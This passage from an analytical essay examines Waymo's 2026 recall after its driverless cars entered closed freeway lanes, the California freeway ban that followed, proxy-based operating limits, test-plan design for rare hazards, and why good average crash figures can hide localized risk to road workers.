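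On 6 November, Waymo narrowed its cars' scope of operation to make such entries less likely. Three more cars entered a coned-off construction zone on 9 November. Waymo then tightened the limits again, and by 11 November all 4,488 cars in the new recall, 26E086, had received the interim remedy.

Also on 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It cited three cars that had entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and one that had tried to pass police on Interstate 280. The police were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them.

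The Burlingame cars are probably the three from 9 November. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, gives 5 November, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) places the incident in the week that began on the 9th. The narrower scope took effect between those dates, so if the later date is right, these cars got past a limit that Waymo had set three days earlier to prevent such entries. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV says the November incidents happened despite a prior restriction.

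Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It filed the recall on 19 November and was still working on a final remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo continues to test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. In early December, FOX 13 News' *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities* mentioned the withdrawal but did not report that freeway rides had resumed.

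### A boundary drawn on stand-ins

Waymo does not use Adelard's three regions to explain these events, so applying them here is an outside interpretation. Construction is a daily feature of American freeways, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, so closed lanes belong in a freeway taxi's operational envelope. A car driving at speed among road workers is outside the safe region. The 24 entries between April and November show that the effective region did not cover every kind of closure.

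Waymo responded by narrowing the conditions under which its cars could operate, but it could not define the new limits by the condition that mattered. A rule such as "stay out of closed lanes" depends on the car recognising that a lane is closed, so a car that misses the cones will also fail to detect that it is breaking the rule.

The limits therefore had to use proxies, variables that are easier to measure and tend to accompany the hazard. Waymo used weather and place as proxies for flood water, and eventually road type as a proxy for closed lanes. Osborne and Hawkins advised engineers to monitor the precise condition, such as loss of grip, rather than rain. Waymo had to use proxies because its cars did not respond reliably to flood water or closed lanes themselves.

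An invented example shows the downside of this. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 freeway trips would meet a closed lane. Public lists of planned roadworks cover 80 of these trips, but also 900 trips on which the lanes turn out to be open. Night trips make up 2,000 of the 10,000 and include 85 of the 100 that would meet a closed lane.

| Limit | Closed-lane trips let through | Harmless trips barred |
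|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| No stretches with listed works | 20 | 900 |
| No freeways at night | 15 | 1,915 |
| No freeways at all | 0 | 9,900 |

Extending the night ban to the whole day stops the last 15 hazardous trips but bars another 7,985 harmless ones, about 530 for each hazardous trip. A company would understandably try narrower limits first, but only the whole-day ban is sure to exclude police traffic breaks, which move along the road and are not on any list of planned works.

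A better solution is to make the closure measurable. For example, road crews could transmit the positions of their cones, much as the lighting system in the drum store could report failed lamps. This would help only where crews had the equipment and switched it on.

According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles within their operational design domain. In Adelard's terms, the DMV is requiring Waymo to extend the effective region. Waymo could not reasonably meet this requirement by deleting construction zones from the written domain, since its cars would still encounter them on freeways.

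### Tests that might have shown the gap

Before Waymo launched its freeway service, employees, journalists and other guests had ridden on freeways for more than a year, and the company had tested its cars over millions of miles on public roads, closed courses and simulated roads, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. The Next Web nevertheless concluded from the spring entries that the service had not been ready.

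Total mileage is weak evidence of how well a system handles rare conditions. Suppose a car encounters one lane closure in every 1,000 freeway miles, and one closure in 200 is a police traffic break. A million freeway miles of testing would include about 1,000 closures but only about five traffic breaks.

A test plan divided into cells would have revealed such a shortage. For example, testing four kinds of closure (ramp signs, cones, works vehicles and patrol cars) by day and by night, with and without another hazard nearby, makes 16 cells. At 299 clean runs per cell, as in the drum store, the plan needs 4,784 runs. If each run takes ten minutes, ten cars could finish in about 80 hours.

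The police could have helped stage realistic closures. eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides* reports that Waymo had already coordinated closely with the California Highway Patrol and its Arizona counterpart for the launch.

Waymo identified the problem of priorities only after the Bay Area entries, so including the other hazard is easier in hindsight. But engineers doing a hazard analysis could have found the problem by asking what the car does when avoiding one danger takes it towards another.

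The software might have passed even under this plan. The spring recall report gives the number of entries but not how many closures the cars handled correctly, which isn't enough to calculate a failure rate. Suppose the fleet encountered 1,000 closed lanes a week in autumn. The 11 entries in 40 days would be a failure rate of about 0.2%, and software with that rate has a 55% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. A large fleet needs a much stricter limit on its failure rate than the drum robot's 1%.

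Fifteen of the 24 entries happened on just three days. Cars with the same software are likely to fail at the same layout of cones, so the 299 runs should use different layouts. Given the clustering, a simple safeguard could be to close a location on every car's map as soon as one car has entered a closed lane there.

Waymo could have found the Phoenix gap without a road test. The construction was planned in advance, so the company could have taken several months of past closures and checked how many its maps would have blocked.

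The June update needed new tests, but the recall report lists the improvements without any test results. Another reason for caution is that NHTSA is investigating whether a software update in late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, and most of the violations came after the company had reported that the fix was deployed, according to Claims Journal.

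### No collisions and a good average

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane incidents of autumn, but so few incidents are weak evidence that such entries are safe. If each entry into a closed lane had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 11 independent entries. The three entries on 9 November were probably not independent, which weakens the evidence further.

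A second recall on the same day concerned a similar mistake that led to a crash. In May, a Waymo car stopped at an intersection when a police officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved off without permission and collided with another vehicle. The software had recognised the signal but stopped obeying it once the officer was out of sight. Waymo completed an update for this fault on 6 November.

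Waymo's overall record is much stronger. The company reports 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers have, figures that Potter also cites. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) did its own analysis of federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling.

These figures support a serious argument against the ban. It could protect road workers and still increase total harm if riders who lose their freeway trips switch to human drivers and those drivers injure more people.

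But a good average does not show that the cars can handle closed lanes, because the containment rule applies to each part of the envelope. Take the human rate of injury crashes as 1 and Waymo's as 0.18. Suppose that one mile in 1,000 runs past a closed freeway lane, and that Waymo's rate on those miles is ten times the human average. The combined rate is

0.999 × 0.18 + 0.001 × 10 ≈ 0.19,

so the reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82% to 81%. Road workers could face a severe risk without any visible effect on the published figure.

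Waymo's percentages also cover all its driverless miles with riders, including those on city streets. Judging whether the ban reduces harm would require separate injury figures for freeways that include road workers, and an estimate of how riders affected by the ban travel instead. Even a favourable result would not show that the cars can recognise a police traffic break.
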